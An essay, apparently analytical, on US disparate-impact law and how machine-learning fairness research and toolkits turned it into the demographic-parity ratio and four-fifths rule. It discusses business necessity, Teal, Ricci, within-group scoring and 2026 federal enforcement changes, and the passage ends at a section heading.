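In announcing the opinion, the Justice Department quoted Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that it would let businesses "hire based on performance". Employers could already do that if they could show that their tests predicted performance, so the opinion matters most to employers that have never checked whether their tests do. The National Women's Law Center (2026) argues that the threat of liability led employers to examine their selection criteria more rigorously.

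### A trained model as its own justification

Employers increasingly use machine-learning models to screen applicants. A developer typically collects records of past employees and chooses a label, such as a supervisor's rating or whether the person stayed for a year. Software then finds the combination of characteristics that best predicts the label. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer can cite the correlation between the model's scores and the label as proof that the model is job-related.

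Barocas and Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that the business necessity defence would usually succeed. Once a court accepts that the label is a legitimate goal for an employer, the model will almost certainly qualify, because the developer built it to predict that label. A defence designed to expose useless requirements would therefore do little to restrain models, even those trained on records of past discrimination.

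Kim, a law professor, replied in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that courts should not accept a correlation alone as sufficient. A model may find patterns that have no sensible connection to the work, and its accuracy may reflect errors or bias in the records. She would require the employer to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and that problems in the data do not explain its results.

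The diploma rule illustrates her concern. Of the people it selects, 52% can do the job, compared with 48% of those it rejects. With 2,000 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so the relationship is not significant at the 5% level. With 20,000 applicants in the same proportions, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million times. The employer could then report a highly significant correlation between diplomas and ability, even though diplomas still predicted nothing within either group. A model trained on the combined data could learn to favour diplomas for the same reason. An analyst would find the problem by calculating the correlation separately for each group.

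That check would not catch a biased label. If supervisors underrate the women who work for them, a model that accurately predicts their ratings will underrate female applicants, and testing it on more ratings from the same supervisors will only confirm its accuracy. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should examine their performance measures for anything that would unfairly change one group's scores, so an employer that followed them could not simply take the label as given.

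Under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, by contrast, a model that predicts a plausible label slightly better than chance counts as "helpful". The former EEOC officials fear that the opinion would give employers wide latitude to use AI tools that nobody has validated against the job's requirements. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that a machine that scores résumés should be judged like any older screening device, by whether it measures what the job requires.

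### Enforcement in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, objecting that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The EEOC stopped pursuing such claims that September, according to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact*. Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* reports that in June 2026 the agency adopted a plan that gives such claims the lowest possible priority and concentrates on intentional discrimination, including corporate diversity programmes that use quotas.

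In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII but not Title VI, and the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under it. When an agency abandons those regulations, victims cannot bring their own disparate-impact suits under Title VI instead.

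The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in April 2026 stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims, according to Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces that act, took the same position on August 7 and announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims "in any context", though it will continue to bring claims of intentional discrimination in credit.

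The EEOC has also been removing its own guidance. In October 2026 it revoked its advice on the use of arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. Its withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines had apparently not become final by early December. The agency plans to remove the guidelines' recordkeeping duties through a separate rule, which must go through public comment. Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only about procedure, records and reporting, so the recordkeeping duties are binding rules but the advice on validation never was.

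The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and workers can still sue under Title VII.

In one such suit, over automated screening, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's software. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims, holding that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software was job-related. The age claim is also subject to a more lenient defence, reasonable factors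 other than age, so a ruling on that claim might reveal little about what business necessity requires of a model.

State law can be stricter than federal law. California's employment regulations require a practice with a disparate impact to be "necessary to the safe and efficient operation of the business" and to achieve its purpose effectively. Some states and cities also require audits of automated hiring tools. Executive Order 14281 directed the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*.

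If an employer in California discovers a racial disparity in its hiring test and keeps the test, rejected applicants may sue under state law or Title VII. If it replaces the test because of the disparity, the federal government may treat the change as intentional discrimination. Evidence that the test predicts job performance would help with both risks, because the employer could defend the test in court and would have less reason to replace it.

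## How computer science reduced the doctrine to equal selection rates

Courts and agencies disagree about how strict business necessity should be, but they all accept that some justification can excuse a disparity. When computer scientists began working on discrimination by trained models around 2009, their definitions did not allow for a justification. Over the next few years the formula hardly changed, but researchers gave it increasingly legal names: first "independency", then "discrimination", then "disparate impact".

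### From independence to "discrimination"

Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, looked for accurate models whose predictions are independent of an attribute such as sex, which is the condition of demographic parity. Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, adapted a common type of classifier to meet it. Their motive was partly legal, since they expected companies that trained models on biased records to face "huge fines".

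In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) defined discrimination as the favoured group's selection rate minus the other group's. In their example, four of five men and two of five women get a job, so the discrimination is 80% − 40% = 40%. They wanted the most accurate model for which this number is zero.

Kamiran and Calders chose this measure because a statistician looking for sex discrimination would compare the same two proportions. They wrote that a statistically significant difference "would indicate discrimination". In court, such a difference would only oblige the employer to justify its practice. Kamiran and Calders reviewed Australian, American and European laws without discussing that defence. One of their examples was a 2011 ruling that European insurers could not charge women less than men, even though men have more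 accidents. But that ruling bans disparate treatment. It stops insurers from using sex to set prices, but does not require men and women to pay the same on average.

Leaving out the business-necessity defence makes more sense for the kind of data they had in mind. They imagined an employment bureau that trains a model on past applications, labelled by whether the company hired the applicant. If companies favoured white men for senior posts, a model that predicts the labels accurately will favour them too. The model's accuracy can't justify a disparity when the labels themselves result from discrimination, and equal selection rates may be a reasonable guess at what fair records would look like.

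In a method called massaging, an analyst ranks the applicants, relabels the most promising rejected women as accepted and the least promising accepted men as rejected, and trains a model on the altered data. If the original records are correct, the relabeling introduces errors. In the two-group example, the analyst would have to mark 100 able people in group A as unable and 100 unable people in group B as able.

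### Statistical parity in Dwork and colleagues

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called the same condition statistical parity in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They considered it insufficient by itself because decisions can satisfy it and still be blatantly unfair to individuals.

Dwork and colleagues proposed starting with a measure of how similar any two people are for the task. A regulator might impose the measure, or a civil rights organisation might propose one. The classifier must then give similar people similar chances of each outcome. This produces parity only if the groups are similar on the measure. Dwork and colleagues also offered ways to enforce parity when the groups differ, and described this as "fair affirmative action".

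Their similarity measure partly serves the same purpose as the job-relatedness requirement. If the invented employer's measure depended only on ability, the ability test would be acceptable, but the diploma rule would not, because it treats equally able people differently. Demographic parity does not need a similarity measure, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that finding one is among the most challenging parts of their approach.

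### Feldman and colleagues' definition

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, gave the formula its legal name. In the notation used here, they define a data set as having disparate impact if

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) ≤ 0.8,

where a is the majority group. This is their generalisation of the four-fifths rule. The number 0.8 had never had much theory behind it. Watkins and colleagues trace it to guidance from a California agency in 1972, and cite an account of the drafting in which it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%.

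Feldman and colleagues note in their introduction that disparate impact is not itself illegal and that "business necessity arguments can be made to excuse" it. In an appendix they add that a college may lawfully consider applicants' grades. But neither their definition nor their methods include the business-necessity defence, and in reporting their experiments they describe raising a ratio above 0.8 as repairing the data "to a legal value".

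### The certification test

Feldman and colleagues designed their first method for an outsider who has an employer's data but cannot see its algorithm. Even a rule that ignores sex can select men and women at different rates if it uses something that reveals sex, such as height. If nothing in the data helps to predict sex, no rule based on those data can produce a large disparity. The outsider therefore tries to predict the protected attribute:

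1. Train a classifier to predict each applicant's group from the other attributes.
2. Find its error rate in each group and average the two. This is the balanced error rate, which is 0 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing.
3. Calculate the threshold 1/2 − β/8, where β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group.
4. Certify the data as free of disparate impact if the balanced error rate is above the threshold.

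The threshold comes from a very crude way of guessing people's groups. Suppose a rule selects a share β of group b and 1.25β of group a, so that the ratio is exactly 0.8. Guess that everyone it selects belongs to group a and everyone it rejects belongs to group b. The guess is wrong for β of group b and for 1 − 1.25β of group a, and the average is

(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8.

A larger disparity would make the guess wrong less often. So if the best possible classifier makes more errors than this, no rule that selects at least a share β of group b can have a ratio of 0.8 or less.

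In the two-group example β is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.45. Guessing people's groups from their ability test results is wrong for 40% of each group, a balanced error rate of 0.40. That is below the threshold, so the outsider cannot certify the data. Guessing from diplomas gives the same error rate. The certification test measures how much an attribute reveals about group membership, but an attribute that reveals a lot can still be essential to the job.

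### The data repair

The paper's second method changes the data so that they pass the test. For each numerical attribute, the analyst finds each person's rank within their own group, then replaces the person's value with the median of the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, this median is the midpoint between the two values.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented SAT scores that average 550 for women and 400 for men, with standard deviations of 100 and 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive the midpoint, 625. After the repair, both groups have an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, but the score no longer helps predict a person's sex, so any cutoff selects men and women at the same rate. An analyst who fears losing too much information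 can make a partial repair, which moves each score only part of the way to its fully repaired value.

The repair treats people with the same original score differently. A woman who scored 500 is half a standard deviation below the women's average and receives about 438, while a man who scored 500 receives 625. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores by sex, so an employer that repaired its test this way would invite a claim of disparate treatment. Feldman and colleagues point out that the analyst could rank people within some other category. Texas does something similar when it admits the top 10% of every high school class to its state university, since a student's school is correlated with race.

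They tried the repair on three data sets, measuring usefulness as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the labels. When they fully repaired a set of income records by sex, usefulness fell only from about 74% to 72%. For German credit records, repaired by age, it fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. They caution that the labels may be faulty, so some of the lost accuracy may not have been valuable.

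The third data set contained the firefighters' exam scores from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which New Haven lost after discarding the results because of their racial pattern. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that any repair has to address the problem *Ricci* raises, but their method does not resolve it.

### Why the formula appealed

An analyst can calculate a selection ratio from two columns of a spreadsheet, one for decisions and one for group membership, while a lawyer defending a hiring test may need a validation study, expert witnesses and years of performance records. The analyst does not need to see the employer's algorithm and can use the same calculation for jobs, loans and rentals.

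The ratio also fits easily into machine learning. Training usually means searching for the model that makes the fewest errors, and a developer can add parity to the search as a constraint:

minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y) subject to P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) ≥ 0.8 × P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a).

"Job related for the position in question" is much harder to write as an inequality.

Parity has another advantage that Raghavan and Kim consider important. Selection rates can be compared without using labels, so biased labels cannot distort the comparison. If a model has learned from supervisors who underrate women, the comparison will still show that it selects women at a lower rate. But the model also learns from those supervisors which women to prefer, so it may choose the wrong ones even when it satisfies parity.

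The formula is simple because it omits most of what a court would consider:

| Part of the legal test | What happens to it in the formula |
|---|---|
| Size of the disparity | Kept, as a ratio or a difference |
| Relevant population | Reduced to whoever is in the data set |
| Statistical significance | Dropped |
| A specific practice that causes the disparity | Dropped |
| Business necessity | Dropped |
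| Less discriminatory alternatives | Dropped |
| Context, such as the job and the area of law | Dropped |

### The ratio in papers and toolkits

Later researchers replaced the 80% threshold with one that users could choose, and some called the condition the "p-rule". According to Raghavan and Kim, much of the academic work that mentions the four-fifths rule has no particular connection to employment and treats the ratio as a general property of fair models.

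Software developers then built the ratio into fairness toolkits, packages that people who train models use to measure bias. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven of them in February 2022. IBM and Salesforce both called the ratio "disparate impact" in their toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Einstein, and suggested an 80% threshold. The hiring company pymetrics described four-fifths in its Audit-AI documentation as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", although it was never a legal requirement. Aequitas also applied the threshold to other measures, including the false positive rate. Fairplay AI used it to monitor mortgages, although federal lending regulations did not mention the four-fifths rule.

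Other tools used more careful names. Microsoft's Fairlearn called the measure a "selection rate ratio" and suggested no threshold. But Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, saw none, and used the 80% threshold from AI Fairness 360 instead. The tutorial *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml* uses the difference between the groups' average outcomes under the heading "Measuring Potential Discrimination".

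Watkins and colleagues counted at least 600,000 downloads of these toolkits. More than half were of Fairlearn, the one they praised. The downloads do not show that anyone mistook the ratio for the law, and Watkins and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove that Feldman and colleagues' paper caused the ratio to spread.

Critics of Feldman and colleagues' definition of disparate impact object mainly to the name. They trace the definition to a rule of thumb in the EEOC guidelines. Turning the rule into that definition meant treating a sign of disparate impact as what defines it, extending the rule from employment to any decision, and comparing each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest selection rate.

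The choice of comparison group can change the result. Suppose an employer selects 50% of applicants from the largest group, 60% from a second group and 42% from a third. The third group's ratio to the largest group is 0.84, which would pass. But the guidelines require a comparison with the group with the highest selection rate, which gives a ratio of 0.70, so the third group fails.

Watkins and colleagues want computer scientists to stop calling the ratio "disparate impact". They fear that firms will treat a passing ratio as proof of compliance and skip the more expensive work of finding out why a disparity exists, though they had no data on how often this happens.

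### Reviewing a practice and training a model

Raghavan and Kim criticize how developers use the ratio, so a better name would not answer their criticism. A court compares selection rates after an employer has made its decisions, to find out whether there is a disparity the employer needs to explain. A developer who trains a model to meet a target ratio uses the comparison before anyone has applied, and removes the disparity without anyone having to explain it.

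Industrial psychologists have also long checked selection rates before using a test, but they would normally consider how well the test predicts performance before deciding whether to change it. An automatic constraint replaces that judgement, and the developer may never see the models that the algorithm rejected. Hiring vendors often work more manually. They test a model, remove the attributes that contribute to the gap, rebuild it and repeat until it passes. If the invented employer's vendor did this, it might remove the diploma, which does not predict ability within either group, but it might equally remove the certificate, which everyone needs to do the job.

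A target also gives firms a reason to game the measurement. Most hiring models give each applicant a score, and the selection rates depend on the cutoff. A vendor could set the cutoff so low that 90% of men and 85% of women pass, a ratio of 0.94 that easily meets the target. But if the employer interviews only the highest scorers, and they are mostly men, few of the women who passed will get an interview.

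The vendor can also choose the test data. Adding well-qualified women to it raises women's measured selection rate without changing the model. Even an honest vendor has to guess who will apply, and a model that produces equal rates in New York may not produce them in Atlanta.

### The ratio as a first screen

Defenders of the ratio can reply that the agencies adopted it to decide which employers to investigate. A developer with hundreds of models to check also needs a quick way to choose which ones to examine.

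Raghavan and Kim think comparing selection rates is a reasonable place for a court to start, because nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have performed. In audits of new models, they would keep this comparison but also check the model's overall accuracy, whether it is less accurate for some groups, and whether the same score means the same thing in each group. Those checks depend on labels, which may be biased, so comparing selection rates remains useful. They also argue that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later claims.

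The four-fifths rule is still a rough screen. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails, with a ratio of 0.75, and the second passes, with a ratio of 0.81, although the gap in hiring rates is half a percentage point at the first and 17 points at the second.

A screen is also useful only if someone investigates what it flags. In the two-group example, the four-fifths rule flags both the ability test and the diploma rule. An employer that investigates can keep the ability test and drop the diploma rule, but a developer who imposes the ratio as a constraint will have to change both.

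## Why selection rates alone cannot settle legality

The four-fifths rule gives the ability test and the diploma rule the same result, and so would any other comparison of selection rates. The argument has four steps:

1. A comparison of selection rates uses only the employer's decisions and the applicants' groups.
2. Whether a disparity is lawful also depends on who can do the job and what other practices the employer could use.
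3. The ability test and the diploma rule select the same number of people from each group, but the employer can justify only the ability test.
4. Any calculation gives the same answer when it starts from the same numbers. A comparison of selection rates must therefore approve both rules or reject both, and either way it is wrong about one of them.

The full figures for the two rules show what the comparison misses.

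| | Ability test, group A | Diploma rule, group A | Ability test, group B | Diploma rule, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, selected | 600 | 360 | 400 | 160 |
| Unable, selected | 0 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Able, rejected | 0 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Unable, rejected | 400 | 160 | 600 | 360 |
| Total selected | 600 | 600 | 400 | 400 |

All 1,000 people hired through the ability test can do the job, compared with 520 of the 1,000 hired through the diploma rule. The selection rates depend only on the bottom row, which is the same for both rules.

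Better statistics would not show which rule in the two-group example is lawful. The selection rates are already exact, and although a significance test also takes account of the number of applicants, that number is the same for both rules too. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that algorithms produce the cleanest evidence of disparities courts have ever had, because anyone with access can run a model on a whole population and compare the results by race. They add that this evidence is only the first step in a claim.

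The argument holds under any standard of business necessity that excuses some disparities and not others, even a lenient one. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the diploma rule might be lawful. But suppose the employer instead selected people whose surnames began with certain letters, and this happened to pick 600 people from group A and 400 from group B. The employer would be liable even under the Office's reading, because the practice is arbitrary and has no plausible connection to the job.

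Even knowing which applicants can do the job does not always settle legality. Suppose two firms use the same written exam, with the same selection rates and the same accuracy. The first could replace it with a practical exercise that works equally well, costs the same and has a smaller disparity. The second hires people to handle explosives and cannot safely use such an exercise. If both keep the exam, the first could lose in court and the second could win, although their records of applicants are identical.

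The size of a disparity, which is all that demographic parity measures, also has a limited role in court. Nachbar's *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* points out that once the plaintiff has established a disparity, American courts ask how good the employer's reason is; they do not weigh the harm to the group against the benefit to the employer. The size matters again if the plaintiff proposes an alternative, because the alternative must have a smaller disparity.

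### Allowing a tolerance

Allowing some difference in selection rates, as the four-fifths rule does, would not distinguish the ability test from the diploma rule, because both have a ratio of 0.67. A minimum ratio of 0.8 would ban the ability test, and a minimum of 0.6 would permit the diploma rule.

A regulator could set a different tolerance for each job, based on how many people in each group can do it. Here, 400 people in group B and 600 in group A can, so the regulator would allow a ratio of 400/600, or 0.67. The diploma rule would still pass, because it selects the right number of people from each group, even though many of them can't do the job.

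A tolerance would also allow smaller disparities that have no justification. If the surname rule selected 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 420 of 1,000 from group B, it would pass the four-fifths rule, but the employer would still have no good reason for using surnames.

### Presuming that every disparity is unjust

A supporter of demographic parity might accept all this and argue that the law should change, on the grounds that unequal selection rates are unjust whatever the employer's reasons. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court traced the gap in test scores to segregated schools, and an employer that selects people by their schooling can carry that injustice into the workplace.

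Raghavan and Kim see some value in comparing selection rates, which they describe as aspirational because it directs attention towards a world without significant differences between groups. But they would treat a disparity as a presumption that the employer can rebut by showing that it reflects relevant differences between candidates. To show this, the employer needs evidence about the job.

If the employer could not rebut the presumption, the law would be very different from disparate impact. Nachbar notes that a legislature could make a disparity enough to establish liability, but American statutes do not. Even *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), which defends disparate-impact liability as a way to hold AI systems accountable, defines the doctrine with an exception for justified practices. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court declined to read a disparate-impact rule into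 the Constitution. It feared that such a rule could invalidate many tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden poor people more, and therefore burden the average Black person more than the average white person.

An irrebuttable presumption would also be a poor remedy in the two-group example. To equalise its selection rates, the employer would have to reject able people from group A or hire people from group B who cannot do the job. Neither would give anyone in group B a certificate. If a training college had excluded them, admitting them would address the cause more directly. The case for equal hiring rates is stronger when people learn a job mainly by doing it, because hiring them then helps them gain the ability.

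### Equal rates and bad decisions

Equal selection rates do not show that an employer has chosen well. Raghavan and Kim observe that a model that makes random predictions passes any test of selection rates. If the hypothetical employer filled 1,000 jobs by lottery, it could expect to hire about 500 people from each group, including about 300 able people from group A and 200 from group B. The lottery would satisfy demographic parity, but the employer would hire slightly fewer able people than under the diploma rule.

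Dwork and colleagues describe three other ways in which decisions can satisfy parity and still be unfair. In the first, an organisation uses the same criterion for everyone without knowing how talent is distributed. Suppose the most talented students in one group tend to study engineering and the less talented ones finance, while in a second group the reverse is true. An organisation that recruits only finance students might hire equal shares of both groups, but because it ignores group membership, it would get the weaker candidates from the first group and the stronger candidates from the second.

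In the second example, an organisation deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that it can later use their failure as a reason to reject the group. The invented employer could hire 500 able people from group A and 500 of the 600 people in group B who cannot do the job. Both selection rates would be 50%. A year later, the employer could present the poor performance of its group B hires as evidence against hiring from that group again.

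Carelessness can have a similar effect. Dwork and colleagues cite firms that are audited to check that they interview enough minority candidates, but that take less care to invite the strongest ones. Suppose the invented employer chooses 500 people from group A by the ability test and 500 from group B at random. All 500 from group A can do the job, compared with about 200 from group B. About 200 other able people in group B are passed over because the employer did not test them. The selection rates are equal, but using different methods for the two groups is disparate treatment.

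In the third example, an advertiser might show an ad to equal shares of two groups, but pick people in one group who are likely to want the product and people in the other who are not. An employer could do the same with a job ad, which would reach both groups equally but draw nearly all its applications from one of them.

### *Connecticut v. Teal*

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered whether a good final result can excuse an earlier disparity. Winnie Teal and three other Black state employees had received provisional promotions to supervisor and done the job for nearly two years, according to Quimbee's *Connecticut v. Teal*. They failed a written exam that they had to pass to keep the position. Of the 329 people who took it, 48 were Black and 259 were white. Of these, 26 Black candidates (54%) and 206 white candidates (80%) passed, so the ratio of the Black pass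 rate to the white pass rate was 0.68.

From the people who had passed, Connecticut then promoted 11 Black candidates and 35 white candidates, which was 23% of the Black candidates who had taken the exam and 14% of the white ones. The state argued that it could not be liable for a disparate impact on Black candidates when its process as a whole had favoured them, an argument lawyers call the bottom-line defence. The Uniform Guidelines gave this defence some support, since agencies generally did not pursue employers whose overall selection process had no adverse impact.

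The Court rejected the defence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, so promoting other Black candidates did not make up for excluding Teal with an exam that might have had nothing to do with the job. The Court left open whether the exam was unlawful, because Connecticut could still try to show that it was job-related.

Justice Powell wrote in dissent that disparate-impact claims are based on what happens to groups, so it was strange to ignore how the group did overall. He also worried that governments with little money would stop testing and hire by quota. His first point has some force, because Teal could not have brought her claim without the group's pass rates. But those rates were evidence that the exam might have been an unfair obstacle, and promoting someone else did not remove that obstacle for Teal.

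A parity check on the final promotions would have missed the problem and instead shown a disparity against white candidates, whose promotion rate was 0.59 times that of Black candidates. A firm that screens applicants with a biased model and then balances its numbers at the interview stage is in a similar position to Connecticut.

### Scoring people within their own group

The most direct way to equalise selection rates is to rank people only against others in their own group. The US Employment Service promoted this method in the 1980s. State job offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test of verbal, numerical, spatial and manual abilities, to decide which applicants to refer to employers. They converted each score into a percentile within one of three groups: Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else.

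Black applicants scored about one standard deviation lower than white applicants on average. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, someone with the average white score is at the 50th percentile among white applicants and the 84th among Black applicants. If 20% of white applicants met a single pass mark, only about 3% of Black applicants would meet it. The offices could refer 20% of each group by using within-group percentiles.

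In 1986 the Justice Department objected that the practice was illegal discrimination. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences studied the matter. *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), its report, edited by Hartigan and Wigdor, estimated that test scores correlated with job performance at about 0.3 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The Employment Service had relied on a figure of about 0.5. In 72 studies with enough workers to compare, the average correlation before corrections was 0.19 for non-minority workers and 0.12 for Black workers.

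The committee also found that the gap in job performance, measured mostly by supervisors' ratings, was only about a third of a standard deviation, much smaller than the gap in test scores. Yet the test did not generally underestimate how well Black applicants would perform and, if anything, slightly overestimated it.

These findings are compatible because the test was a weak predictor. Suppose scores and performance have a correlation of exactly 0.3 within each group, and white applicants average one standard deviation higher in score and a third of a standard deviation higher in performance. A Black applicant and a white applicant with the same score then have nearly the same expected performance. But if the pass mark is the average white score, a white applicant who would perform at the average white level has a 50% chance of passing, while a Black applicant who would perform at that level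 has a chance of about 17%.

The committee recommended that the job offices continue to adjust scores, because a single ranking would wrongly reject a larger share of capable Black applicants. But the test also rejected white applicants who would have done well. Within-group scoring did not help them, and it treated two people with the same score and almost the same expected performance differently because of their race.

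In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress barred employers and job offices from adjusting scores, using separate cutoffs, or "otherwise alter[ing] the results of" employment tests because of a protected trait (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l)). It included no exception for business necessity or good intentions.

The ban covers employment tests, not a bank's credit scores, although lenders have their own duty not to treat applicants differently because of race or sex. It is less clear whether a model that scores résumés is an employment test. If it is, an employer may not give each group its own cutoff, even though separate cutoffs are the most accurate way to achieve parity.

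### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

An employer might instead discard a test for everyone after seeing that the results differ by race. New Haven did this with its 2003 fire department exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. The U.S. Supreme Court recorded how many candidates passed in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
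| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Both exams failed the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. The city could consider only the top three scorers for each vacancy, so the ten people eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were all white. Seven white and two Hispanic firefighters were eligible for captain.

The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to develop the exams. The firm interviewed officers, rode along with them and gave most of them questionnaires about their work. It included extra minority firefighters in this research so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. Two-thirds of the assessors for the oral exam were minorities. The firm was also due to write a technical report on the exams, but the city did not ask for it. The city's lawyer advised the board in charge of the results that "a statistical demonstration of disparate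 impact" was enough by itself to justify race-conscious remedies.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It accepted that the pass rates would have required the city to defend the exams, but held that a disparity "and nothing more" was far from a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact suit. It found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative. Discarding the results because of race was therefore disparate treatment.

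As an alternative, the city had suggested changing the weights of the written and oral exams, which were 60% and 40%. Different weights would have let the city consider Black candidates for the vacancies. The Court replied that the city had not shown that other weights would be equally valid. The city also suggested treating candidates with similar scores as tied, which would have made more minority candidates eligible. The Court held that adopting this method after seeing the results would have violated the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by race.

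Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that the city had good reason to doubt the exams. The 60/40 weighting came from an old union contract, and nobody had established that it identified the best officers. The Second Circuit later allowed Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, to bring his own disparate-impact claim against the weighting. He had received the highest score on the oral exam for lieutenant but ranked 24th overall.

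In *Ricci*, the city's lawyer treated the disparity alone as grounds for race-conscious action. An employer that understood the business-necessity defence might have asked for the technical report first. The Office of Legal Counsel nonetheless cites the case as an example of how disparate-impact doctrine pushes employers towards racial balancing.

### Changing a model to reduce a disparity

The Court in *Ricci* also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Legal scholars disagree about whether changing a machine-learning model is more like designing a new exam or discarding the results of an old one.

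In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, Kim also argued that *Ricci* does not prevent employers from revising a biased model for future use. The firefighters had relied on the exams. Frank Ricci, for example, spent more than $1,000 on preparation and studied for 8 to 13 hours a day. Applicants have not made such efforts to satisfy a model that nobody has used yet. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim added that there is no single correct model to which anyone is entitled. Developers must choose the data, the label and the attributes, and they may choose differently to remove a bias. She distinguishes this from favouring people because of their race.

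Other scholars, including Barocas and Selbst by Nachbar's account, think the law probably prohibits adjusting a model to change its racial results. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers avoid many techniques that use an applicant's race or sex as an input because they worry about liability.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that using race to decide how much another fact reveals about a person is not necessarily disparate treatment. For example, a past arrest may be weaker evidence of crime for people in a racial group that the police arrest more readily. A model that uses race can account for this and may become more accurate. This is different from adding points to everyone in the group, but courts might still object because two people with the same record could receive different scores on account of their race.

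Other techniques use group membership only while training the model. The developer checks how each possible model affects each group, but the finished model never receives an applicant's race or sex. Some scholars hope this will avoid a claim of disparate treatment. In *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley questioned whether this approach avoids unequal treatment in practice.

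Lipton and colleagues created artificial hiring data in which employers had chosen people only by work experience. Women had less experience on average, and they also had longer hair. When the researchers trained a model to reduce the gap in selection rates without seeing anyone's sex, it favoured long hair. This helped men with long hair and hurt women with short hair, including some whom the original process would have hired. Hair length had nothing to do with the work, and the model used it because it helped to reveal sex. They concluded that if a decision-maker wants to reduce a disparity, openly treating the groups differently can be both more accurate and fairer to individuals. In American hiring, however, Congress most clearly banned the open method.

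Nachbar proposes dividing a change to a model into two decisions, whether to stop using the old model and what to use instead. He thinks courts should rarely object to the first, because it affects everyone and applicants seldom have a right to a particular selection process. The firefighters in *Ricci* were unusual because they had studied for the exams and their union contract had set the terms. But if a developer choosing the replacement keeps changing neutral attributes until the racial balance looks right, the successive versions will document that purpose in detail, and a court may treat the changes as intentional discrimination.

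Employers would benefit from clearer rules. Scherer, King and Mrkonich, in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, propose that courts and agencies approve certain techniques for reducing disparities, so that employers could use them without risking liability for disparate treatment. The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In a formal opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel objects even to neutral changes meant to alter the racial balance. Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can overrule the opinion, so this position may not last.

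The invented employer could avoid most of this dispute by replacing its diploma rule with the ability test. The selection rates would stay at 60% and 40%, and the employer would be making the change to hire people who can do the job. A model trained to satisfy demographic parity would be harder to defend, because its developer would have chosen it to equalise the groups' selection rates.

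## What equal selection rates cost in accuracy

The hypothetical employer makes no mistakes if it hires by the ability test. To equalise its selection rates, it would have to reject some able applicants or hire some unable ones.

Computer scientists count both as errors when they measure accuracy, which is the share of people for whom the decision matches the true outcome. A group's error rate is the share of its members for whom the decision does not match, or P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a).

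### The minimum number of errors

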